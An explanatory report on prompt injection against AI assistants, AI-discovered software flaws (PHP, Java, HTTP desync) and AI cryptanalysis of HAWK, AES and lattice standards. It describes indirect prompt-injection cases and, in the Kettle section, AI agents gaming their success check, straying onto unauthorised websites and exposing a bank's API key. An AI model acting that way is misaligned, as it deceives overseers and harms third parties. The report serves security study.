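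In the first examples, the attacker was the person typing to the model, and the result was usually no worse than an embarrassing reply. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described a more serious form, which they called indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in a web page or a message and waits for somebody else's model to read them. The attacker needs no access to the application, and the victim may never see the instructions.

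In August 2023, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described a hypothetical attack. (The NCSC does not publish most of its employees' surnames.) A bank offers customers an assistant that can answer questions and move money. An attacker sends a customer a payment request with instructions hidden in the reference field. When the customer later asks about their spending, the assistant reads the reference and sends money to the attacker. David C already suspected that prompt injection might be inherent in the technology. By that October, OWASP had put it first on its list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models.

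Real cases followed in well-known products. The Record mentions attackers who used prompt injection to uncover the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing search engine and to steal secrets through GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot. In June 2025 the security company Aim disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email could make the assistant leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and gave it a CVE number. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists an earlier such case, although many accounts treat EchoLeak as the first in a major product. In February 2025 GitLab, a widely used platform for software projects, published a CVE record for a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to read private discussions.

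### The expected-behaviour objection

Some vendors have answered reports of prompt injection by saying that the model is behaving as expected or that the problem isn't a security bug. In 2025, for example, Google declined to treat hidden instructions that reached its Gemini assistant as a security bug and classed the attack as social engineering, which means deceiving a person. MITRE's entry partly supports this position by describing language models as "designed to treat all instructions as legitimate". On that view, a model that obeys an email is working as designed, which is also what Intel said of its processors in 2018.

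The vendor's answer that the model did nothing unusual is a good one when a user persuades a chatbot to be rude to them. It is much less convincing when a stranger's text makes an assistant reveal the user's files, because the user had a rule about who could read those files long before the assistant was installed. The vendor may be right about the model and still have sold a product that breaks that rule.

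The vendors that have issued CVE numbers seem to draw the line roughly here. GitLab's flaw exposed discussions that the software marked as private. In August 2026 Amazon issued a number for a flaw in its Strands Agents Tools, software that lets a model run programs. The tools were supposed to ask a person for consent before running a program, but according to GCVE a crafted prompt could bypass this step. In both cases the product had an explicit rule, so nobody had to decide what the model should have understood.

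Such records are still rare. In August 2026 GCVE's *CWE-1427* page listed only 19 vulnerabilities under the prompt injection entry, while CVE was adding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities that year. Vendors may be classifying cases under other types, fixing their own online services without requesting a CVE number, or rejecting the reports. Because the count doesn't show which of these is happening, it is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is.

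### The argument over SQL injection

In December 2025 David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the common comparison between the two had become dangerous. Many experienced web developers, he wrote, assume they are the same kind of problem and expect the same kind of solution. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and values differently. A language model does not separate them, since it only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

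He proposed a different comparison, the "confused deputy", an older term for a program that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he called a language model "inherently confusable" and concluded that they should limit what a confused model can do. He endorsed a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the developer would give the stranger. If an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, it may not be a good use for a language model.

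This advice conflicts with the official catalogue. MITRE named the weakness "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", which suggests that proper neutralization is possible. MITRE also rates careful cleaning of user input as highly effective, a rating that the CWE guidelines reserve for measures that are "frequently successful in eliminating the weakness entirely". MITRE's first example supports the rating in one narrow case. A program that expects two catalogue numbers can reject anything else, so an attacker can't insert instructions. The same check doesn't help a program that summarizes emails, because a legitimate email can contain almost anything.

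In its second example, MITRE adds a line to the instructions telling the model never to reveal a secret, and claims that this "significantly" reduces the risk. MITRE then suggests keeping the secret out of the prompt entirely. This is the better fix, because the model has no secret to leak, and it is much closer to David C's advice.

The disagreement arises partly because a catalogue and a security agency do different jobs. In a note in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (April 2026), MITRE plays down the distinction between control and data on the grounds that CWE describes insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or training. That is a sensible way to sort entries, but a developer choosing a defence needs to know whether the component can keep instructions and data apart.

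David C's claim that SQL injection is now rarely seen in websites is less well supported. SQL injection came second in MITRE's 2025 ranking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*. Both can be true, because the ranking uses published vulnerabilities in all kinds of software and doesn't measure what share of websites are vulnerable. But the ranking makes his warning more worrying, because developers have known a reliable fix for SQL injection for many years and still make the mistake often enough to put it near the top.

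### Old flaws in new software

A study of GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, gives reason to doubt that language models have brought many new kinds of flaw. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. The most common types were code injection, with 24 cases, and command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. All three are much older than language models, and the researchers found no evidence of a new type of coding mistake specific to this software.

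After excluding software that had little to do with language models, the researchers then drew a random sample of 100 advisories and classified them again using OWASP's list of risks. An advisory could fall under several headings. Problems with outside components and dependencies appeared in 44, excessive permissions for the model in 20, and prompt injection in 18. In seven advisories, prompt injection, excessive permissions and careless handling of the model's output occurred together. In one typical sequence, an attacker's text influences what the model passes to a tool, the program doesn't check that input, and the tool runs it as a command. The advisory records only the last step, as command injection.

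The label "command injection" is correct and points to a useful repair, which is to have the program check everything it passes to the tool, whatever the source. But the label omits how the attacker reached the tool. A developer who repairs one tool may therefore leave the next one open to misuse through the model, and anyone counting labels will see only another command injection.

The finding that there are no new types of weakness is therefore less decisive than it sounds. The researchers looked for new types among CWE labels, which people choose from a catalogue with few entries specific to AI. MITRE's April 2026 selection of weaknesses that matter for AI products has 17 entries, only four of them unique to AI. The study covered published advisories for open-source packages, whereas EchoLeak was in a commercial online service. The study is good evidence that most flaws in this software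 are ordinary and that ordinary defences still work against them, but it is weaker evidence about prompt injection, which can occur in a product whose code contains no conventional mistake.

In late 2026 indirect prompt injection still had no settled place in the catalogue. The notes to CWE-1427 say that cases where the instructions come from a third party's text might have a different root cause and need a different entry. MITRE also discourages assigning vulnerabilities to the neighbouring entry, *CWE-1426*, which covers products that fail to check a model's output. Somebody reporting a hostile email that takes over an assistant may therefore have to choose the closest available entry.

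## Software flaws found by AI, 2024 to 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were finding thousands of software flaws. Most of the publicly described findings were new examples of known types of flaw. James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, investigated whether AI could also invent new ways of attacking websites, and found what he regards as a new vulnerability class.

### Many flaws of familiar types

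Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an autonomous system called NOVA that examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months. According to Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026), NOVA confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities, an average of between three and four per project. By comparison, the whole CVE list grew by 10,740 entries in August 2026, about twice as many as in January.

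Unit 42 said that 99.4 percent of NOVA's findings had not been reported before, but the types of flaw it named were already known. They include faulty access control, code injection and path traversal, in which an outsider's request reaches files outside the folder it should be confined to. CWE has entries for all of these. Unit 42 also classed 92 percent of the findings as problems of meaning or logic that conventional fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random or altered inputs, would have trouble finding. The figure doesn't show what assumption each programmer made, so a few flaws of an unnamed kind could have gone unnoticed among them.

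Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared flaws that AI had probably found with all the others. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that half of the first group let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the rest. Google rated 39 percent of the AI-found flaws low risk and 58 percent medium, compared with 69 and 28 percent of the others, which leaves about 3 percent of each group above medium. Google thinks the difference is mostly because researchers point their AI systems at important infrastructure.

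The share of AI findings that belong to known classes would be hard to measure reliably. CVE records have no standard tag for flaws found by AI, and Markovic (2026) writes in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that cloud companies often repair such flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. Counting CWE labels would not give a reliable figure either, for the same reason as in the GitHub study of software built on language models.

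Familiar kinds of flaws can still do a lot of damage. An AI agent called Hacktron found a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. Google treats this as an early sign and not yet a trend. Google saw attackers use about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026.

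### PHP and Java, October and November 2026

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP fixed two flaws that let an outsider take over a web server without a password. Nearly 70 percent of websites use PHP. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that officials from the United States to Japan told companies to install the fix or consider taking their sites down, and that Wikipedia switched off some services while installing it.

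People had been close to finding these flaws for years. *php2shell* (2026), by Calif, the security company that found them, traces their history to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser discovered that outsiders could attack PHP through its memory limit. PHP stops a program that exceeds this limit. Esser thought the problem serious enough to keep his exploit private. In 2020 somebody told the PHP project that very long variables could use up the memory and leave temporary files behind, which looked like a housekeeping problem. A professional audit found the same behaviour in 2024, but nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it, and it stayed unfixed.

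Calif began its own audit of PHP at the end of July 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. Calif's researchers expected to find nothing critical, because they believed every laboratory had already used AI to search PHP for flaws. Within a few days they had the first pieces of an attack. They said it helped to ask questions based on Esser's old work.

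OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol and that another company, Wiz, discovered both flaws independently. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) instead lists Wiz among the organisations that later verified them. Independent discovery would be stronger confirmation, since someone who verifies a finding already knows where to look.

Nobody disputed in 2020 or 2024 that PHP ran out of memory, but there was no known evidence that this mattered for security. Wiz described the route from memory exhaustion to a working exploit as "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", so it is hard to blame the auditors for missing it. But their failure to exploit the problem was weak evidence that it was harmless, as one would expect from Dullien's theory of weird machines. The AI probably contributed most by making a long and discouraging search practical.

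The Java flaw that followed in November supports this guess about cost. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, quotes Calif as saying that its researcher Quang Luong found the flaw in an hour and wrote a working exploit in two more, using less than $200 worth of AI. Several other companies confirmed it. Calif acknowledged that no single exploit works everywhere and that each system may need different steps. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) names the model as GPT-6 Cyber and refers to a series of flaws, though the government warning Greig describes covers only one.

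That flaw is memory corruption, as was the overflow described in the 1972 Anderson report. Java protects programs written in it from such errors, but it cannot protect itself the same way. The Perl interpreter had a comparable weakness in 2005.

### How people check what an AI reports

The simplest way to detect a flaw is to see whether the program crashes, as Miller and his colleagues did in 1990. Testers now often build the program with extra checks that stop it as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't, so they also catch overflows that would have gone unnoticed. When such a check fires, something has almost certainly gone wrong. But the check reveals little about what an attacker could do with the error, and it misses any flaw that involves no improper memory access, such as a shop's website showing one customer another customer's invoice.

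A tester looking for flaws of that sort has to know which rule the program should enforce. NOVA reads a project's code and history, picks out likely flaws and writes a proof of concept for each. It runs each proof of concept in a clean environment because the machine the AI has been working on may have odd settings or leftover files. NOVA then prepares a possible patch and a report for the maintainers.

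A maintainer still has to read the report, because a working demonstration may show only that an administrator can do what administrators are allowed to do. If the demonstration stops working after the patch is applied, the finder has probably understood the cause, though a patch can also block one way of exploiting a flaw and leave others open.

All this takes time, and much of it goes on reports that turn out to be worthless. Sabin writes that security researchers had grown sceptical of AI-generated reports because so many proved to be minor bugs or false alarms. The burden on a volunteer rises quickly as the quality falls. If checking one report takes t hours and a fraction p of the reports are genuine, the volunteer spends

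t / p

hours for each real flaw. With two hours per report, that is four hours when half of them are genuine and 40 hours when one in twenty is. Somebody who can produce a report in a minute has little reason to notice the difference.

Projects can protect themselves by asking for a proof of concept before they read anything else, since running a program is quicker than following an argument. But applying this rule too strictly could exclude real problems, such as those described in PHP's 2020 report and 2024 audit, neither of which came with an exploit.

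Accurate reports also create work, because somebody has to repair each of NOVA's 14,090 flaws and every organisation that runs the software then has to install the repair. The security company Dataminr found that the median time to install patches had risen from 32 days to 43.

Secrecy is also harder to keep when many people can find the same flaw with the same models. Krazit writes that the companies involved tried to keep the PHP flaws quiet until the patches were ready and "almost pulled it off". OpenAI afterwards drew up a five-stage plan for handling AI-found flaws, based on the PHP case. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the plan leaves maintainers to decide who learns of a flaw first.

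### Kettle's choice of field

In August 2026 Kettle presented a system called the HTTP Terminator at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences. *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes how he built it to invent attack techniques, test them on real websites and prove their effect, with as little help from him as possible.

Kettle chose HTTP desync attacks, also called request smuggling. A large website often has a front-end server that receives visitors' requests and passes them to a back-end server over a shared connection. The requests arrive one after another, and both servers have to work out where each one ends. If they disagree, the back-end may treat the end of one visitor's request as the start of the next visitor's. An attacker who can cause this disagreement, using what Kettle calls a trigger, can interfere with other people's requests. In some cases the site starts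 sending responses to the wrong visitors, and the attacker receives pages meant for someone else, which may include that person's login credentials.

Kettle had spent four years on these attacks and given four conference talks about them. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) explains that he wanted a subject he knew well enough to tell if the system presented public knowledge as a discovery. When he simply asked a model for new techniques, many of its answers seemed to come straight from his own publications. The best answers were also old, but obscure enough to convince a newcomer that they were new.

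He also set a demanding standard for what would count as a discovery. A trigger that works on several unrelated servers is probably a real discovery, while one that works on a single server may be an ordinary bug. He treated any idea as only a lead until it had worked on someone else's live website, because a model that reads one server's source code can easily produce tricks that fail in any realistic combination of servers.

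### Reinventing an unpublished technique

Before building the system, Kettle tested whether models could come up with something he had invented but never published. They could not have learned it from their training data, and he already knew it worked.

The technique, which he calls the protocol ruler, reveals whether a front-end server rewrites the text it passes on. Servers refuse text beyond a certain length. If the front-end lengthens the text, the back-end refuses shorter inputs than it otherwise would, and the difference in length shows how much the front-end added.

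Kettle asked the best models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic how to detect this kind of rewriting. None of their answers contained the technique. A narrower question, which ruled out one easy solution, raised the success rate to 5 percent. When he added a hint, an older technique of his own that had led him to the new one, the rate fell back to zero. The older technique involved timing, and the models kept proposing timing attacks instead of building on its use of a length limit.

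Shortly before publication, Kettle repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same kind of hint, the success rate rose from 0 to 30 percent. This is a small experiment on one technique, and Kettle does not report the number of attempts. The increase is still hard to attribute to chance unless there were very few. It also suggests that a model's failure to invent something can be out of date within months.

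Even a 5 percent success rate is useful to someone who can test every answer cheaply. With twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The difficulty is to recognize the good answer among the other nineteen, and most of Kettle's work went into that.

### Thirty thousand ideas and one test

Kettle varied the prompt each time, because asking the models the same question thousands of times would mostly have produced the same answers. He divided 138 technical specifications for how web and email software should communicate into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. A model proposed a few triggers for each fragment. After removing duplicates, he had 30,000 candidate triggers.

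The system tried them on 30,000 websites whose owners allowed such testing through bug bounties or similar programmes, and sent each less than one request per second. It found roughly 700 vulnerable sites, a little over 2 percent.

His detector is simple. The system picks an ordinary request q that always gets the same response, which we can write as R(q). It then sends a candidate c over one connection and q over another, as if they came from two different visitors. Let R(q | c) be the response to the ordinary request this time. The detector registers a possible flaw if

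R(q | c) ≠ R(q).

This test checks a single rule, that one visitor's request must not affect another visitor's response. It isn't based on a known attack or on a prediction of what a disturbed response will look like, so it can detect kinds of interference that have no name yet. The tests of AMD's processors against a hardware-software contract had the same advantage.

A website can change its response for unrelated reasons, so the system repeated its tests and followed up promising cases with variations taken from known attacks, to see whether it could provoke a third response different from the first two. This also helped Kettle separate triggers that fitted an established type of desync from those that didn't.

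The test misses any flaw that harms a visitor without altering the response to the ordinary request. Kettle realized that the system was provoking many other kinds of dangerous behaviour without detecting them, so he added a second check for responses that looked strange in themselves, such as ones that mixed readable text with binary data.

The most productive trigger came from a sentence about a label that belongs only in servers' responses. Kettle writes that he would never have paid much attention to it. The model's more elaborate version of the idea failed on every site, but a simpler one affected more than 200 sites, including an American bank's, on several makes of server.

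### Agents that passed the check without a result

A disturbed response shows that something is wrong, but a company's triage staff usually want to see what an attacker could gain. Kettle used AI agents to demonstrate this, and they were poor at it. Even the best models repeated the mistakes of inexperienced testers and reported normal behaviour as a vulnerability.

The agents also found ways to pass the check without stealing anything. Each had to specify a feature that would identify the stolen response, and some picked one that also appeared in the response to their own attack. Kettle moved the decision into ordinary program code that the agents could not change, and closed the loopholes as they appeared. He reports that the system eventually produced no false positives.

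At one stage, some agents sometimes left the assigned website and tried to attack another that they were not authorised to test. In another case, an agent preparing a proof of concept accidentally obtained a bank's long-lived API key, a kind of password that one program uses to identify itself to another. Permission to test a site is only a partial safeguard if the agent doesn't reliably stay within it or if a successful test exposes real data.

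For months, a less obvious fault in the test system damaged every candidate of a certain kind before sending it, so valid ideas appeared not to work. The system then flagged a server belonging to Meta, but only because of another bug. Kettle investigated the server by hand and mentioned its behaviour to two collaborators, who ran their own scan and broke into a login server that the HTTP Terminator should have detected. He discovered the fault when he looked into why it hadn't. After the repair, many triggers that the models had generated long before turned out to work, including the one that led to the bank's key.

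Anyone reading the results during those months would have concluded that these ideas were no good. Fogh's failed 2017 experiment similarly misled some readers, but he had published his conditions, so others could question his test. When an automated system discards thousands of ideas a day, fewer people can question the test. One remedy is to plant a few flaws known to work and confirm that the system still finds them.

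### Shared-Parser Confusion

Kettle calls the last stage of his method the cascade, in which each confirmed finding becomes the starting point for new ideas. He had the system propose explanations for what it had observed and consider whether those explanations had wider consequences.

In one case involving the response-only label, the model identified the rule as one written for responses. A parser, the part of a program that works out the structure of incoming text, would misapply the rule to requests if the server used the same code for both. On some runs, the model also produced a broader hypothesis that a request could exploit any feature meant for processing responses.

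Kettle saw that the idea applied widely, because servers have many features for handling responses and hardly anyone had tested what happens when a visitor's request invokes them. It also explained behavior that had puzzled him, such as servers obeying instructions in requests when those instructions make sense only in responses. He named it Shared-Parser Confusion.

Kettle then searched for earlier work, and the closest he found was an attack on the Apache web server by the researcher Orange Tsai. He considers the overlap with his idea partial, because Tsai had concentrated on Apache and had not generalized the attack to unrelated servers. Shacham's work overlapped with that of earlier hackers in much the same way, but he supported his claim with a general construction, while Kettle has so far supported his with a number of examples.

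Shared-Parser Confusion has the form of a vulnerability class. It breaks the assumption that a server will apply only the rules for requests to a request, and the same mistake turned up in products from different makers. Kettle tested websites from the outside, so he could see that servers followed the wrong rule but not why. A plausible explanation is that two parts of the program share code, but confirming it would mean reading each server's source code.

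Kettle credits the system with proposing the idea and himself with validating it, and writes that "neither of us would have discovered it alone". The system did not generate the idea consistently and could not identify it as more valuable than its other outputs. Kettle recognized its value because he remembered the unexplained cases.

### Response forking and other unproven leads

The check for strange-looking responses revealed what may be another class of vulnerability. On one site, a single request produced two different responses, a behaviour Kettle calls response forking. Unlike the usual desync attacks, it didn't require two servers to disagree about the length of a message.

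In theory, an attacker could use the extra response to make a site send pages to the wrong visitors. The attack didn't work on the site where Kettle found the effect, and when he looked for a site where it would work, he found different flaws. The effect exists and appears to be new, but nobody has shown that it breaks a security rule. Kettle lists it as evidence of a new kind of desync that the system could not prove in practice. Two other ideas from the cascade are in a similar position, and he has invited readers to try to exploit one of them.

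A model found one confirmed flaw by accident when it strayed from its task and produced a muddled attack of another type. A random variation and the newly extended check happened to suit that attack, which revealed a previously unknown vulnerability in Apache Traffic Server. The vulnerability has since been patched and given a CVE number.

### Reactions to the HTTP Terminator

The manufacturers' responses are the strongest outside evidence. Apache issued a patch, BeyondTrust asked Kettle how to reproduce a flaw that turned out to affect many of its products, and the bank traced its problem to a misconfigured Citrix server. These responses confirm individual flaws but don't directly show whether Shared-Parser Confusion is a new class. That judgement comes mainly from Kettle, who is well qualified to make it, but he also invented the system, and his employer sells AI testing tools that draw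 on the work.

*James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026), a Risky Business podcast interview from 17 August, accepted that AI can do original security research but warned listeners not to expect a single prompt to produce an army of robot hackers. Hughes (2026) says in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, written for PortSwigger, that WIRED's coverage identified the cascade as the stage where human experience still mattered most.

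Kettle has published the system's source code, so other researchers can repeat the tests or apply the method to another subject. He expects the method to transfer best to subjects where a program can judge the results. He recommends that researchers who would rather work by hand, and don't want an AI to make the same discoveries first, choose a topic where automatic evaluation is extremely difficult.

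## AI results in cryptography, 2026

Kettle expects AI research to work best where a program can judge the results, and cryptography meets that condition only in part. Cryptographers call a method an attack if it breaks a system with less work than the designers promised, even when the remaining work is far beyond anyone's means. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. An attack that finds the right one in 2¹⁰⁰ steps is 268 million times faster than trying them all, but on a machine that does a trillion steps a second it would take

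2¹⁰⁰ / 10¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ seconds,

or about 40 billion years. People could test the SIKE break of 2022 by running it, but nobody can run an attack like this one, so specialists have to judge it on paper, as they did with Chen's failed claim in 2024.

### HAWK and weakened AES, July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Each attack cost roughly $100,000 in model usage, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

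The first attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets people prove that a message comes from them. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a NIST competition after two years of expert review. Claude took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected cost of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, which is

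2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million

times less work. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post by an outside cryptographer, explains that the designers had published a weakened version as a challenge, and that the attack on it runs in a few hours. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. But the attack roughly halves the effective key length, so HAWK would need keys twice as long, and its main advantage over its competitors was efficiency. The cryptographer thought that NIST was now very unlikely to standardize it.

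Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key, so the check does not depend on the expertise of the researcher who supervised Claude, who was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and announced it on NIST's public mailing list at publication.

The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten successive rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how strong the full cipher is. Claude sped up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, depending on how one measures the running time. The attack is still impractical, because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing and would then have to perform about 2⁸⁹ operations.

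Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the subject first. Anthropic also consulted academics, whom its announcement does not name. The outside cryptographer was unsure how real the speedup was, because an analysis on paper can miss overheads that running the attack would reveal. Anthropic also released a record of Claude's reasoning. The record helps explain where the idea came from, but readers still have to check the idea itself.

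An attack on a weakened cipher can also be easy to check. Claude found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. In July, Anthropic had not finished studying the LEA attack but was already much more confident in it than in the AES attack, because a researcher can choose a random key and see whether the program finds it.

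Neither of the main results revealed a new kind of weakness. The AES attack extends a long line of published work, and the outside cryptographer wrote that the HAWK attack mostly applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Claude also nearly missed both results. In its first runs on AES, it kept saying that there was nothing easy to find, and it began to search properly only after a researcher told it that models tend to assume the task is impossible. One of two Claude agents working on HAWK dismissed the central idea as infeasible before the other made it work. Fogh's colleagues had given a similar reason in 2016 for not testing Intel's processors. A model's failure to break a cipher is therefore weak evidence that the cipher is strong, unless the people reporting it also explain how thoroughly the model searched.

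### The lattice papers, 16 to 30 November 2026

On 16 November Anthropic sent drafts of four papers on lattice cryptography to a selected group of independent cryptographers and to the US government, giving them two weeks to read the results before publication. Chen, by contrast, had published his paper at once, which let hundreds of strangers search it for errors.

Rumours began before the two weeks were over. In *The world is not ending*, the reporters Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recall talk that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. A practical method for solving all such problems would break most encryption. Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was almost sure the AI companies had found something, but he could not tell which rumours to believe. On 28 November the Guardian reported that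 AI companies were holding back findings that might undermine the security of the whole internet. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the formation of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry who offered to assess such findings.

The title of the main paper leaked after Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a cryptographic hash of it so he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a short string computed from a text that lets anyone check a guess at the text without revealing it. Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash.

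Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote on 30 November that certain structured lattice problems could no longer be expected to be hard for quantum computers, if the result was correct. NIST's new standards depend on these problems. At that point he knew only the title of the work and what he had heard about it. He saw no immediate danger, so he could not understand why Anthropic had not published as soon as the rumours started. Anthropic released the papers later that day. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the update Aaronson then added, which says that the computation the attack requires also grows exponentially with a second quantity, the rank, so its effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can improve that part.

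### A better growth rate and a practical attack

The standards are ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the final forms of Kyber and Dilithium. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on secret keys and ML-DSA to sign data. Both rely on a structured version of learning with errors, in which the numbers come in k blocks of d numbers each. An algebraic pattern within the blocks lets software store keys compactly and calculate with them quickly. Both standards set d to 256. The middle version of Kyber has three blocks, which gives the 768 numbers mentioned earlier.

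Claude's main result is a quantum algorithm that takes advantage of this pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time, leaving out less important factors, as

d^(poly(k) · log d),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the number of blocks, k, which is the rank in Aaronson's update. If k stays the same and d increases, this grows faster than any fixed power of d but much more slowly than an exponential. Specialists had expected the difficulty of the problem to grow much faster.

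An attack's growth rate describes how quickly the number of steps increases as the problem gets larger, but it is a poor guide to the number of steps at a particular size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^d steps and a new one takes 2^(10 · (log₂ d)²), where d is the size of the problem.

| Block size d | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^640 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,000 |
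| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^1,440 |

The new attack is far slower than the old one for blocks of 256, slightly faster for blocks of 1,024 and far faster for blocks of 4,096. It is a great mathematical advance, but it does not make blocks of 256 any less secure.

The real attack is in a similar position. CIRG calculated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For comparison, NIST's security target for the smallest version of ML-KEM is roughly the difficulty of finding a 128-bit AES key. The stronger versions of both standards add blocks and leave d at 256, so the attack would need even more operations against them.

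CIRG used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it would need, so the outside check on an AI result relied partly on AI. This reliance hardly affects the conclusion about present systems, because even if the estimate were too high by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, the attack would still need more than 2⁵⁰⁰ operations. It is less clear how far somebody could improve the attack, because neither CIRG nor its models had much time to look for a better one. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but considers it an open question whether they will make real systems easier to break.

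The other three papers support the security of unstructured lattices, which lack the algebraic pattern and need larger keys. Aaronson recalls asking in 2022 why NIST did not accept the larger keys, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. According to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes, Anthropic said the attack had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, but still counted them among the strongest public-key systems available.

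CIRG nevertheless advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It recommended the highest security level each application can support, and hybrids that combine systems based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. It also wanted NIST to standardise more systems with different designs, even less efficient ones. It asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each.

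In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Keegan Ryan (2026) of Trail of Bits, which had reviewed the AMD flaws in 2018, told people already using the standards to do nothing for now. He said that a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys was a greater risk than the attack, and he expected specialists to need weeks or months to work out the consequences. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to move to them faster, starting with the systems at highest risk.

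### What a machine-checked proof shows

Anthropic published its lattice results with proofs checked by the program Lean. Lean would have rejected a proof containing an error like the one in the ninth step of Chen's algorithm, so readers did not have to search every page for one.

Lean can establish that a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, but not that the statement means the same thing as the sentence in the paper. If a paper claims that an attack finishes within a certain number of steps, somebody has to define a step for Lean. If that definition leaves out part of the calculation, Lean can correctly accept a proof of a weaker claim than readers have in mind. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. If it begins "for every key with the following properties" and no key has them all, almost any conclusion follows.

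The organisations that publish such proofs acknowledge this limit. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean by AI, carries a notice that Lean has checked the proofs without gaps but that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the original ones. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Richard DeMillo, one of the three Bellcore researchers who described the fault attack on RSA in 1996, applied the point to the lattice papers. He wrote that formal correctness does not make a Lean theorem equivalent to every published claim, and linked to Anthropic's own list of places where the Lean version departs from the papers, which helps readers see what they need to check themselves.

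Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that Lean code contains important evidence, but that readers should run certain tests first if an AI wrote it. About 45 percent of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. However, Lean had recently needed a repair for a soundness bug, the kind that might let it accept a false theorem, and an AI that is rewarded for passing a check may look for ways around it. In many cases, nobody had yet run the recommended tests systematically.

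The remaining work requires a specialist, but it is still much smaller than checking a whole proof because the specialist can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement. Lean can confirm the formula for the lattice attack's running time, but the judgement that ML-KEM is safe for now depends on CIRG's estimate of what that formula means when d is 256.

### The unpublished weaknesses, December 2026

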